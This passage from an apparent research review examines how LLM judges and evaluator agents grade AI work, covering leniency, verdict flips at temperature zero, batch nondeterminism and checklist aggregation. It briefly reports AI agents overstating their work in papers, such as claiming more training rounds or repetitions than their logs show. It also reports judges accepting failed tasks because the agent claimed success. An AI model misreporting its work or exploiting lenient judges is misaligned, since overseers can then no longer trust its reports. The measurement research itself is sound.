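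Some newer studies still find a tendency to accept. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges that decided whether AI agents had completed tasks on a computer. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one overall, and by about two to one for the strongest judges. The judges relied much more on the agent's own account than on the screenshots, so they often accepted a failed task when the agent ended by claiming success. MechEvalAgent has some protection against this because the agent that repeats the experiment can't see the original report.

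Other studies find judges that are too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge of legal answers failed about 15% of the answers that humans accepted and passed about 3% of those they rejected. It tended to fail answers that were accurate but lacked detail. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three recent models on seven sets of essays, dialogues and chatbot answers scored on graded scales. On six of the seven sets, all three models gave lower average scores than the human raters. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest the raters may have followed conventions missing from the written criteria. If so, unclear criteria made these judges stricter than humans, as the redundancy item did in MechEvalAgent.

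The most relevant comparison for evaluator agents is *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026), which tested three judges with tools, Gandalf, Archipelago and AAAJ. On one of two collections of work, AAAJ wrongly accepted 181 more items than Gandalf in each complete grading, while Archipelago wrongly rejected 45 more. The underlying model also mattered. With GPT-5.4, Gandalf wrongly accepted 78 fewer items and wrongly rejected 44 more, while Archipelago wrongly accepted 27 fewer and wrongly rejected 238 more. Leniency therefore depends on the combination of model and software, so a team that uses an evaluator agent has to measure it for its own setup.

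Judges in the same study can also be too lenient or too strict. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes one judge that overlooked repetitive test code, which the rubric prohibited, and another that failed an answer for lacking a phrase the rubric did not require. The first judge was lenient about repetitive code, whereas MechEvalAgent was strict about copied code.

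### How leniency can make verdicts change

A judge that always excuses a fault gives the same verdict on it in every run. Lin saw something similar on exam questions without a published rubric. The judges gave nearly every answer the same high mark, and their marks varied less between gradings than on any other group of questions.

Leniency has a different effect if it appears in only some runs. Suppose a project should fail an item, and the agent finds the fault in every run but notices a loophole that excuses it in only some. If it notices the loophole in one run out of ten, three independent runs give a split verdict 27% of the time. If it notices the loophole in half the runs, the figure is 75%. At nine runs out of ten, it is 27% again, but most runs now give the wrong PASS.

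A stricter prompt can therefore make an agent more accurate but less consistent. If the prompt reduces the chance of an excuse from 90% to 50%, wrong PASS verdicts become rarer, but split verdicts become almost three times as common. A developer who looked only at agreement between runs would think the prompt had made the agent worse.

*MBABench-2.0* (2026) contains evidence that false PASS verdicts can appear in some runs and not others in this way. To test a judge agent that grades financial spreadsheets, the researchers prepared two examples for each of 109 criteria, one that met the criterion and one that deliberately violated it. The judge graded all 218 examples three times. It missed the violation in 11 of the 327 verdicts on violating spreadsheets and wrongly failed a correct spreadsheet in 1 of the other 327. Even on clear criteria, nearly all of its few errors were false PASS verdicts.

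All three verdicts were correct for 207 examples, and at least two were correct for 217. Since there were twelve errors, ten examples must have had one wrong verdict and one example must have had two. No example had three wrong verdicts, so whenever all three agreed, they were correct.

The researchers made the violations unambiguous, so the judge may have overlooked them in some runs rather than excused them. The test also had no unclear criteria, such as "key design choices", for which an agent could find the same excuse each time and wrongly give a PASS in all three runs.

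## The same prompt sent again: judges at temperature zero

Unlike an evaluator agent, a single-call judge has the same evidence in every run, so any change in its verdict must come from how the model produces its answer. Most repeat tests of such judges use chatbot answers instead of research, and many set the temperature to zero, which in theory makes the output identical every time.

### Sampling and temperature

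A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a score zᵢ for each possible next token i, and the software turns these scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where T is the temperature. Suppose the only plausible next tokens are PASS and FAIL, and PASS has a score one point higher. The software then picks PASS 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and over 99% at 0.2. The formula has no value at zero, so there the software simply takes the token with the highest score, a method known as greedy decoding.

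Greedy decoding removes the deliberate randomness, but the model's token scores can still differ slightly between runs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, setting the temperature to zero made two judges more consistent, but not fully consistent.

### Rounding, batches and near-ties

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in language models. The next number above 1 that BF16 can store is about 1.0078. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, and 1.0043 rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1 again. In the more precise 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same total.

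If the order never changed, the rounding errors would be the same every time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, gives evidence against the common explanation that the order changes because the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) may finish their parts of a sum at different moments. A GPU that multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times returns exactly the same result each time, and computing a model's next token normally involves no operation whose order depends on timing.

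The order in which a server adds the numbers depends on how many other requests it is handling. The server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size varies with traffic. In a large batch, each core can add up all the numbers for one request by itself. In a small batch, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and then combine the partial sums. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different scores at busy and quiet times.

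Such small differences matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On a different configuration, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so greedy decoding picked "have" instead. The model computes each token from the ones before it, so a single swap can change everything that follows, including the verdict if a judge writes its reasons first.

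Models that reason at length before answering have more opportunities to diverge. Yuan and colleagues ran models on twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, using greedy decoding. A small reasoning model's accuracy on competition maths problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the twelve combinations. For a model of similar size that doesn't reason at length, it was 1.71 points. In FP32, each model had the same accuracy on all twelve.

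Another possible source of variation is the mixture-of-experts design of many large models, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Some software limits how many tokens an expert accepts from a batch, and *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023) notes that a full expert leaves some of its assigned tokens unprocessed. If the expert takes tokens in order of arrival, shuffling the requests in a batch can change which tokens it drops, as *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) points out. Another user's text can then cause the expert to skip part of the judge's prompt. Services that set no such limit avoid this problem.

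### Batch-invariant computation

Adding up each request's numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size, fixes the batch-size problem. To do this, Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the three kinds of operation in which a model adds up long lists of numbers. One is attention, which combines information from earlier tokens. The usual attention software divides the list into however many pieces will keep the cores busy. The new version fixes the size of the pieces, so a list of 1,000 always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

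To test this, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero. The usual software produced 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two answers picked at random would have matched word for word less than 8% of the time. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With the batch-invariant software, all 1,000 answers were identical. Since Qwen3-235B is a mixture-of-experts model, this means that expert routing caused no variation of its own in this setup.

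Batch-invariant software is slower, taking 42 seconds in a speed test with a smaller model for work that normally took 26. It also guarantees identical results only when the runs use the same type of GPU. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes a system that extends the guarantee across GPU types by restricting the arithmetic to a single standardised operation. A team that runs an open model on its own machines can use these methods, but customers of a commercial service depend on what the provider offers.

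Batch-invariant computation can also hide how close a decision was. If PASS and FAIL are nearly tied, adding the numbers in a fixed order gives the same verdict every time, but a trivial change to the prompt, such as an extra space, might still reverse it.

### Four judges and ten re-runs

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, measured how often verdicts change on a commercial cloud platform at temperature zero. The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared each answer from ten AI models with a fixed reference answer and either chose the better one or declared a tie. The questions came from Arena-Hard (500 questions) and AlpacaEval 2 (805). Ayyagari ran every comparison ten times on the same answers, then did the same with three Claude models as judges.

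The table gives pairwise flip rates, which count a change from a win to a tie as a flip. It also gives the flip rate among only the comparisons where the judge changed its verdict at least once.

| Judge | Arena-Hard, all | Arena-Hard, changed at least once | AlpacaEval 2, all | AlpacaEval 2, changed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 39.6% | 5.29% | 39.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 34.0% | 0.24% | 35.1% |
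| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 37.8% | 9.71% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | 39.8% | not completed | not completed |

On Arena-Hard, the main judge gave the same verdict in all ten runs for 87.5% of comparisons. For the other 12.5%, two runs picked at random gave different verdicts about 40% of the time. That rate would be 20% if every comparison had split nine to one and 56% if every one had split evenly, so many of them were close to evenly divided. Only 26% of them had just one run that differed from the rest.

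For the main judge on Arena-Hard, three runs would have revealed only about 60% of the comparisons whose verdicts changed over ten runs. The share of comparisons with split verdicts over three runs is 1.5 times the pairwise flip rate, or about 7.4%.

A third collection, MT-Bench, suggests that missing context makes verdicts less stable. Each task has two questions, and the second may refer to the first, for example by asking the model to revise its previous answer. The judges scored each answer from 1 to 10 without seeing the other question. For the main judge, the order of two models' scores changed between runs in 5.4% of cases on first questions and 7.5% on second questions. The judge and platform were the same for both, so the missing context probably left more verdicts close enough for small numerical differences to change them.

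The main judge's overall rankings stayed mostly the same across runs, because changes in opposite directions largely cancel out over hundreds of questions. The same models made up its top three and top five in every run, and no model went from beating the reference answers overall to losing to them. But two Llama models with AlpacaEval 2 win rates of 39.6% and 39.3% swapped places in four of the ten runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rankings varied more, and its top three on Arena-Hard differed in at least 51% of pairs of runs.

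Ayyagari could see only the judges' outputs, so the study doesn't isolate why verdicts flipped. Ayyagari suggests rounding that varies with batch size, expert routing and hardware differences as possible causes. The study also didn't prevent the platform from returning stored answers, so the true flip rates may be higher. If Claude Haiku 4.5's repeats included more stored answers than the other judges', that would explain part of its apparent consistency.

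### Why a second study found four times as many changes

Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, ran a similar test in October 2026. GPT-4.1 judged answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to 500 questions from a newer version of Arena-Hard. Three runs at temperature zero, with nothing changed between them, gave GPT-4.1 mini total scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100. But on average, two runs disagreed about the outcome (win, tie or loss) on 21.2% of the questions. Between the first two runs, the verdicts on 56 questions moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and those on 49 moved towards o3-mini, so the total hardly changed.

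Only 2.0% of questions switched from one winner to the other, and the remaining changes were into or out of a tie. If a checklist allows only PASS or FAIL, a judge that wavers between a tie and a slight preference might always choose the same verdict, or it might switch between the two.

Some reversals were serious. One question asked for a program and included three worked examples, so Yorke could run both submissions on them. GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three and o3-mini's passed them all. The judge clearly preferred the failing program in a May test, then preferred the passing one in an August repeat. Neither test fixed the exact version of the judge model, so an update may have contributed to the reversal.

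Both studies count any change between win, tie and loss, and both average over pairs of runs. They differ in most other respects.

| | Ayyagari, main judge on Arena-Hard | Yorke, unchanged default setup |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 |
| Answers compared | Ten models against one reference | Two models with similar overall scores |
| Judge calls per outcome | One | Two, with the order of the answers reversed |
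| Verdict in each call | Win, tie or loss | Five levels, from −2 to 2 |
| Runs | Ten | Three |
| Changed outcomes | 4.94% | 21.2% |

Yorke's scoring method gives an outcome more ways to change. Yorke averages the two calls and counts any positive result as a win for GPT-4.1 mini. If one call gives 1 and the other −1, the result is a tie. If the first call gives 2 in the next run, the average is 0.5 and the tie becomes a win, even though each call still favours the same answer. Using two calls also makes a change more likely. If each call changed independently on 5% of questions, at least one would change on almost 10%. But the half-point averages explain little of the gap, because counting them as ties lowers Yorke's figure only to 19.3%.

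The choice of models probably explains more. Yorke picked two models whose published head-to-head result was close to 50%, so many questions had no clear winner. Among questions that the judge had scored as exact ties in a separate run, 43.4% changed outcome between the other runs. Where the judge had clearly preferred one answer, about 5% changed, which is similar to the main judge's average in Ayyagari's study. Ayyagari's reference answers on Arena-Hard came from an early version of GPT-4, and the ten newer models probably beat many of them easily.

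Yorke suggests that the output format may matter most. When the judge gave only a verdict and no reasoning, between 2.0% and 7.0% of outcomes changed. A shorter output has fewer points at which two runs can diverge. However, this setup also removed other instructions, and under the standard criteria the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. Ayyagari's judges also explained their choice before giving a verdict, so reasoning alone can't account for the gap. The amount of reasoning may matter, since Yorke told the judge to write its own answer to each question before comparing the other two.

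The choice of judge model alone could also explain a fourfold difference. On Ayyagari's Arena-Hard comparisons, the flip rates of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 differ by a factor of 40. The two studies differ in too many ways to show how much each difference contributed.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* defines the flip rate differently, as the share of verdicts that differ from the majority. When ten runs split nine to one, this gives 10%, while the pairwise measure gives 20%. Its average flip rate of about 14% also comes from judges at a temperature of 1, so it isn't directly comparable with either of the other two studies.

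### What changes when the judge is an agent

In an agent, an early difference can change the evidence as well as the text that follows.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, recorded 60,000 runs of AI agents trying to fix software bugs. They tested three models, each with two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools) and at two temperature settings. Each combination attempted the same 500 tasks ten times.

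The runs typically diverged within the first 1% of their length. Two runs of the model DeepSWE-preview typically first differed at the fifth output token at temperature 1 and at the 56th at temperature zero. For Qwen3-32B, the first difference moved from the ninth token to the 32nd. Temperature zero therefore delayed the divergence but didn't prevent it, and the agents' total scores varied at least as much between runs as they did at temperature 1.

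In one task, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero wrote the same 93 tokens of reasoning about a fault in Django, a framework for building websites. At the 94th token, one run wrote "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run searched one file and put its new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and fixed the fault.

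This example shows how two runs can diverge, but it doesn't prove that the first search decided the outcome, because later differences between the runs could also have affected it. Researchers could test this by restarting the agent many times from each of the two searches and comparing how often it succeeds.

As in Yorke's study, the total stayed steady while many individual results changed. With one of the two scaffolds, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks on average, and its totals over ten runs stayed within about five points of one another. Over five attempts, it would solve 52.9% of the tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time, so about 37% would be solved in some attempts and not in others. For Devstral-2, the strongest model, that share was about 27%. Bjarnason and colleagues studied agents that repair software, so these rates don't show how often a grading agent would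 change its verdict.

*SaaS-Bench* (2026) describes a similar pattern in agents that use office software. Scores in one set of repeated runs ranged from 0 to 0.679, although every run started from the same state. The study attributes this to small differences at points such as choosing which application to open first. Scores varied most on tasks that involved several applications.

An agent's tools can also add variation. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, by Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, lists slow or unstable outside services, tool errors, time limits and retry rules as sources. In the paper's tests, an agent had 120 seconds to answer a question, and running out of time counted as a wrong answer. If an evaluator agent's test script has a similar limit, a slow computer could turn a PASS into a FAIL.

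For these reasons, we can't simply apply a flip rate measured on single-call judges to agents. Suppose an agent grading the sarcasm project from the introduction opens the log in seven runs out of ten. It passes the item on design choices whenever it has seen the log and fails it otherwise. Two runs of the agent would disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), while a single-call judge that followed the same rule and always received the same files would never change its verdict.

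An agent can also be more consistent than a single-call judge. It may find the same log through different searches, and it can run the code to settle a question whose answer a single-call judge would have to guess. Many checklist items have clearer answers than a choice between two similar chatbot replies. The first judge agent that graded the papers from *Into the Unknown*, for example, rarely changed its verdicts.

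Even with batch-invariant computation, an agent would repeat itself exactly only if its tools also returned the same output every time. If a script prints how long it took, for instance, the agent receives slightly different text on each run and may act differently from that point on.

Researchers could separate the two sources of variation by saving everything an agent collected in one run and asking the model to judge that record many times. Any changes in the verdict would come from how the model reads the evidence, because the evidence itself is fixed. Repeating this with records from other runs would show how much more the verdict varies when the evidence differs.

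## Into the Unknown: two grading agents and 52 papers

Kim, Lee and colleagues had two agents grade the same 52 AI-written research papers four times each. Claude Opus 5.5 gave steadier verdicts than GPT-6-Astra on single checklist items, yet its grades for whole papers changed about three times as often. This can happen because a paper passes only if every item does.

### What a paper has to pass

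The benchmark, *Into the Unknown*, starts from fifteen papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. For each paper, a scientist who had worked on it proposed a follow-up that nobody had published, as far as they knew, and set the conditions it had to meet. One follow-up, for example, is to find a faster way to choose the next measurement in an automated experiment. An AI agent receives the original paper with its code and data, the proposed follow-up and all the conditions. It then runs the experiments and submits a new paper with code and logs.

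The conditions fall into three groups. Integrity means the paper truthfully describes what the agent did, completeness means the required files and sections are there, and sufficiency means the work meets the scientist's standard.

Claude Opus 5 drafted the checklists and task descriptions from the scientists' answers, and the scientists made 112 edits. Some of these removed ambiguities that could have led to split verdicts. The draft for the measurement problem required an improvement on the "vast majority" of five test functions, and the final version requires one on at least four. In a laser project, a scientist clarified that "seeds" in one item meant a simulation's random-number seeds, not seed lasers.

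The checklist format comes from *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), where a project's score is a weighted average of its items, so one changed verdict changes the score only slightly. The main metric of *Into the Unknown* is stricter, because a paper fails if it fails a single item. In the counts Alfaqeeh and colleagues published, a paper has about 79 items on average, of which about 18 concern integrity.

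None of the 135 papers met all the conditions. Only 21 passed on integrity, and only one was complete. A paper could fail on integrity by overstating the work done, even if it invented no data. One paper claimed 400 rounds of training where the logs showed 320, and another claimed ten repetitions where the agent had done nine. Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked a sample of reported numbers by hand and estimate that about four in five of the unsupported ones were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run.

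### Steadier items, less steady grades

GPT-6-Astra graded the 52 papers in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Claude Opus 5.5 graded them in Claude Code. The table gives the unanimity rate over four runs, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| What had to stay the same | GPT-6-Astra in Codex | Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of an integrity item | 87.6% (85.3–89.7) | 92.7% (90.4–94.6) |
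| Rating of a completeness or sufficiency item | 89.7% (88.4–91.0) | 94.9% (93.9–95.8) |
| Overall grade of a paper | 86.5% (78.8–94.1) | 57.7% (47.1–68.0) |
| Whether it passes integrity | 86.5% (78.8–94.1) | 69.2% (57.7–80.8) |
| Whether it passes integrity and completeness | 100% (100–100) | 78.8% (68.6–88.5) |
| Whether it passes all three | 100% (100–100) | 98.1% (93.9–100) |

The overall grade appears to record the first condition that a paper fails. It stayed the same for 45 of the 52 papers with GPT-6-Astra and for 30 with Claude Opus 5.5. The intervals for the two judges don't overlap on the overall grade or on either kind of item, so the reversal is probably not due to chance. The intervals overlap slightly on integrity alone.

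If the 52 papers had checklists of average length, they had about 915 integrity items in total. GPT-6-Astra changed its rating on roughly 113 of these items and its integrity verdict on 7 papers. Claude Opus 5.5 changed its rating on fewer items, about 67, but changed its integrity verdict on 16 papers. Claude Opus 5.5 had about four times as many changed verdicts per changed rating as GPT-6-Astra.

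Some of the changed ratings could not have affected a paper's result. Kim and colleagues compared exact ratings, and some items have more than two levels. On one item, the agent rates the paper's arguments as sound, having minor issues or unsound, and only the top level passes. A move from "minor issues" to "unsound" counts as a change even though the item fails both times, and so does a move from FAIL to "unresolved". Such changes may partly explain GPT-6-Astra's lower stability on items.

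### One item out of forty

Suppose a checklist has n items, item i passes in a single run with probability pᵢ, and the items are independent. The whole paper then passes with probability

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ,

and four runs give it the same verdict with probability P⁴ + (1 − P)⁴.

If a paper has 40 items that each pass in 99% of runs, P is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. The paper therefore fails in about a third of runs, even though the judge fails any particular item in only 1% of them. The table compares this paper with one whose items are even steadier and one that has an obvious fault.

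| Invented paper with 40 items | Items with the same verdict in all four runs | Paper passes in a single run | Paper has the same verdict in all four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every item passes in 99% of runs | 96% | 67% | 21% |
| Every item passes in 99.9% of runs | 99.6% | 96% | 85% |
| 39 items pass in 95% of runs, one never passes | 82% | 0% | 100% |

The judge is least consistent on the third paper's checklist items, but its verdict on that paper never changes. One item fails on every run, and that failure decides the verdict however the other 39 are graded.

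The verdicts on items graded in the same run are probably not independent. An agent that overlooks a log file may misjudge several items at once, which concentrates the failures in fewer runs. If a paper has 40 items and each passes in 99% of runs, the chance of passing the whole paper could be as low as 60%, if no two items fail in the same run, or as high as 99%, if all 40 fail in the same runs.

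Kim and colleagues also counted the papers that passed at least 90% of the items in a group, which suggests how many papers narrowly failed. On integrity, this looser rule raises the number of passing papers from 21 to 31. With about 18 items to pass, each of the ten additional papers failed only one, or perhaps two if its list was longer. A single different verdict could therefore have changed the result for most of them.

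Verdicts can still change from run to run under the looser rule. A paper whose 40 items each pass in 99% of runs would almost always pass. But if each item passes in 90% of runs, the paper gets the required 36 passes only 63% of the time, and four runs all agree on the verdict about 17% of the time.

Human graders also disagree more about whole results than about parts of them. *CoworkerBench* (2026) tests AI agents on office work and counts an attempt as a pass only if it meets every check. Two human reviewers reading the same attempt reached the same overall verdict 73.9% of the time. The AI judge agreed with a reviewer in 82.0% of readings.

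Long checklists don't necessarily make a judge fail work that should pass, though. For 150 attempts in *CoworkerBench*, the human reviewers agreed on every check after discussion. The judge passed eight attempts that they had failed, each time because it missed a fault, and failed none that they had passed. Several other studies found the same leniency.

The wording of a single criterion can also keep an agent from passing a task. *ShellBench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday computer tasks, leaves a result unresolved if no criterion fails but the judge finds one ambiguous, and it counts unresolved results as not passing.

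### When a judge passes nothing

Kim and colleagues suggest that GPT-6-Astra's changes were more often on papers that already failed for another reason, while Claude Opus 5.5's were more often on deciding items. The paper-level results support this. GPT-6-Astra never passed any of the 52 papers on both integrity and completeness, so its two figures of 100% come entirely from repeated failures and don't show how steady it would be on a paper close to passing. Even for papers like these 52, zero changes are compatible with a true rate of change of up to about 6%.

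Claude Opus 5.5 was more lenient. Its combined verdict on integrity and completeness changed for eleven papers, so it must have passed each of them in at least one run. One paper passed all three conditions in at least one run and failed in another. GPT-6-Astra did all 540 gradings behind the benchmark's main results and never passed a paper on all three conditions. The finding that no paper met the scientists' standard might therefore have been different with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge.

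Because Claude Opus 5.5 was more lenient, it also had more opportunities to change a grade. Under GPT-6-Astra, each of the 52 papers could receive only two overall grades, failed on integrity or incomplete. Claude Opus 5.5 also gave grades from later stages. It changed its grade on 22 papers, 16 of them on integrity. The other six must have passed integrity in all four runs and changed at a later stage, which no paper reached under GPT-6-Astra. The fairest comparison is therefore on integrity, where Claude Opus 5.5 changed its verdict on 16 papers and GPT-6-Astra on 7.

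GPT-6-Astra's verdicts on integrity were more stable than its low pass rate alone would explain. In Alfaqeeh and colleagues' study, it graded 135 papers four times each and gave a pass on integrity in 90 of the 540 gradings. If it had given passes at random at that rate, all four runs would have agreed on about 48% of the papers, but they agreed on 124, or 92%. However, many of the papers had several integrity faults and were easy to fail. The verdict changed between runs on the other eleven papers. If those were all by the three agents that had any success on integrity, the changes affected about a quarter of those agents' 45 papers.

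Kim and colleagues chose GPT-6-Astra as the default judge because its paper-level results were more reproducible. Reproducibility alone is a risky basis for choosing a judge, since one that failed every paper would be perfectly reproducible. A better test would use papers close to the pass line, including some that experts agree should pass.

The model and the software changed together, as they did when Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 of the benchmark's papers, so the study can't show which caused the difference. Running each model in both programs, with the same file access, would separate their effects.

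Each judge may also grade its own company's agents differently. In the regrading by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 failed fewer integrity items than GPT-6-Astra had. The gap was 8.6 percentage points for papers by Anthropic's agents, 2.2 for OpenAI's and 3.8 for open-weight models. With so few papers, the variation between these groups could easily be due to chance.

### How four runs become one verdict

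The benchmark's published results combine four runs of GPT-6-Astra, but Kim and colleagues describe the method in three ways. In the main text, they say they report an item-level average of the four runs. In the caption of the main results, they say an item passes if at least three of the four runs passed it, and a tie counts as a failure. In the appendix, they mention only a majority vote, without specifying whether it is on items or papers.

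The published counts show that the paper-level results are not averages. The four runs gave 90 passes on integrity, an average of 22.5 papers per run, but the reported total is 21. The caption's version is the most likely, because Alfaqeeh and colleagues found a consensus verdict for each item in the released data. The average may refer to the separate figures for the share of items passed.

The result depends heavily on whether the vote is taken on each item or on the whole paper. Suppose each of the four runs fails a paper on one item, a different one each time. The paper passes if the vote is on items, since every item has at least three passes, but it fails if the vote is on the whole paper, since all four runs failed it.

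The next table is for the earlier paper with 40 items that each pass in 99% of runs, assuming that items and runs are independent.

| Method | Chance that the paper passes |
|---|---|
| A single run | 67% |
| Three of four passes needed on each item, then every item must pass | 98% |
| Every item must pass in a run, then three of four runs must pass the paper | 60% |
| Four of four passes needed on each item, then every item must pass | 20% |

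The last row extends MechEvalAgent's all-pass rule across runs, so every item must pass in every run. If the paper should pass, voting on each item first removes most of the accidental failures. But the vote also discards real faults that the judge rarely detects. If the judge detects a fault in one run out of four on average, the vote discards it 74% of the time.

The repeat study compared single runs, so its percentages don't measure how stable the combined verdict is. Claude Opus 5.5 gave only 30 of the 52 papers the same grade in all four runs, but a vote across runs on each checklist item could make its final grades much steadier. Measuring this would require grading each paper eight times and comparing the combined grades from two sets of four runs.

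### The judge against the scientists

A judge can also be consistently wrong, so Kim and colleagues compared their grading with the scientists' opinions. For each original paper, a scientist who had worked on it read three follow-ups by AI agents, in random order and without the agents' names, and answered three questions about each. The researchers split the answers into separate criticisms, then checked whether the checklist covered each criticism and whether the judge agreed with it.

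| Question | Criticisms | Covered by the checklist | Judge agreed, where covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper achieve the goal of the follow-up? | 41 | 100% | 100% (91.4–100) |
| What major weaknesses would a reviewer point out? | 133 | 94.0% | 83.2% (70.1–92.4) |
| Is it near the original paper in quality and impact? | 73 | 75.3% | 63.6% (50.0–79.6) |

These percentages pool all the criticisms. Averaging over papers instead gives 80.3% agreement on the second question and 68.7% on the third.

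Agreement falls as the questions move further from what the scientists wrote in the checklists. On quality and impact, the judge agreed with about 35 of the 73 criticisms and took a different view on 20, while the checklist didn't cover another 18. Kim and colleagues don't find this surprising, because the checklists contain only necessary conditions and leave judgements of scientific merit to experts.

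The perfect score on the first question is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scientists who answered it had also helped to set the conditions, so the checklist already reflected their views. The comparison also starts from criticisms, so a judge that failed every item would agree with every criticism the checklist covers. It can therefore reveal faults that the judge missed, but not good work that the judge wrongly failed.

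In one case, the judge and the scientist disagreed about a follow-up on modelling the forces between atoms. Two checklist items cover whether published research motivates the new method and how seriously the paper engages with that research. The judge rated both highly, with high confidence, because the paper compared its method with several earlier ones. The scientist objected that the paper only summarised the earlier work and never explained how it had led to the new method.

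## Items settled by a rule and items settled by judgement: the VeeReview reruns

Some checklist items need no AI model. A short program can check whether a project folder contains a plan file, and it gives the same answer every time. In *VeeReview*, Dautovi and Wu (2026) repeatedly graded the same work against a four-item checklist, where a fixed rule settles one item and an AI judge settles the other three.

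### One rule and three judged items

VeeReview grades pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared code project. Its checklist follows the V-Model, an engineering scheme that pairs each level of design with a kind of test.

| Design work | Matching check | Settled by |
|---|---|---|
| A stated requirement | Evidence that the change meets it | Judge |
| A decision that affects the whole system | A test of the running system | Judge |
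| A new or changed interface between components | A test of the components together | Judge |
| Changed logic inside a module | A unit test, which tests a small piece of code by itself | Rule |

An item is "matched" if both the design work and the check are present, "build-only" if the check is missing and "verify-only" if the design work is missing. It can also be "not applicable", or "unverified" if the judge cites evidence that isn't in the pull request.

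The judge is Qwen3 32B, an open model that Dautovi and Wu ran on a laboratory workstation at temperature zero. It is a single-call judge, so ordinary software collects the code changes, reviews and test results and puts them in the prompt. The judge then grades and explains all the items in one response.

The rule depends only on files. If the pull request changes the program's logic, the item is matched when the pull request includes a test file or the project already has one with a similar name. Otherwise, it is build-only. If the logic hasn't changed, the item is not applicable. The judge writes an explanation for this item too, but can't change the verdict.

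### What changed between runs

Dautovi and Wu graded 19 pull requests three times each. The overall score was the same in all three runs for only 5 of them, and for 10 it differed by at least a full point. Checking four items on each pull request across the three pairs of runs gives 228 comparisons, and the verdict differed in 56 of them (25%).

In what the paper calls a separate comparison, the rule-settled item never changed, while the three judged items changed in 26% to 39% of cases. This is consistent with the 56 changes found in the 228 comparisons. If the rule-settled item never changed there either, the judged items changed in 56 of their 171 comparisons, or 33%.

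The rate of change for rule-settled items must be 0%, because a rule that reads the same files gives the same verdict. Including these items lowers the average. When they make up one item in four, the overall rate of change falls from 33% to 25%, although the judge is just as inconsistent as before. Average agreement rates for two checklists are therefore hard to compare unless we know how many of their items a simple rule could settle.

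The judge also made mistakes on facts that a program can check. Dautovi and Wu found 77 explanations stating that the pull request added no test, and 21 of these were for pull requests that did contain a test file.

A rule's verdict also doesn't depend on how well an author describes the work. Dautovi and Wu compared 1,454 pull requests by AI agents with similar ones by humans in the same projects. The agents' work was matched more often, by 16 to 18 percentage points on the judged items and by 6 points on the rule-settled one. Agents also more often linked their work to a reported issue and included tests. After adjusting for these differences and for size, Dautovi and Wu still found gaps of 7 to 11 points on the judged items, but no clear gap on the rule-settled item (−1.2 points, 95% confidence interval −3.9 to 2.4).

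The judge may have been responding partly to presentation. But the items measure different things, and adjusting for included tests removes part of what the rule measures. Without that adjustment, the gap on the rule-settled item was 3.1 points, and its interval still included zero.

### A repeatable rule can be wrong

Dautovi and Wu warn that the reruns show the rule is repeatable but don't show that it is valid. The rule's weak point is that it compares file names. Suppose a pull request changes how an online shop calculates refunds, in a file called "payment", and the project already has a file called "test_payment" that only checks card numbers. The rule marks the item as matched in every run, although nothing tests the new calculation.

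Two people who had not worked on VeeReview independently graded 25 pull requests to check its verdicts, then settled their disagreements with Dautovi, who had built the tool. VeeReview was supposed to match the settled labels at least 80% of the time on every item. It matched them 4% of the time on requirements, 32% on system design, 60% on interfaces and 44% on the item settled by a rule. The verdicts on the rule-settled item never changed between runs, but they matched the human labels less often than the verdicts on interfaces, which did change.

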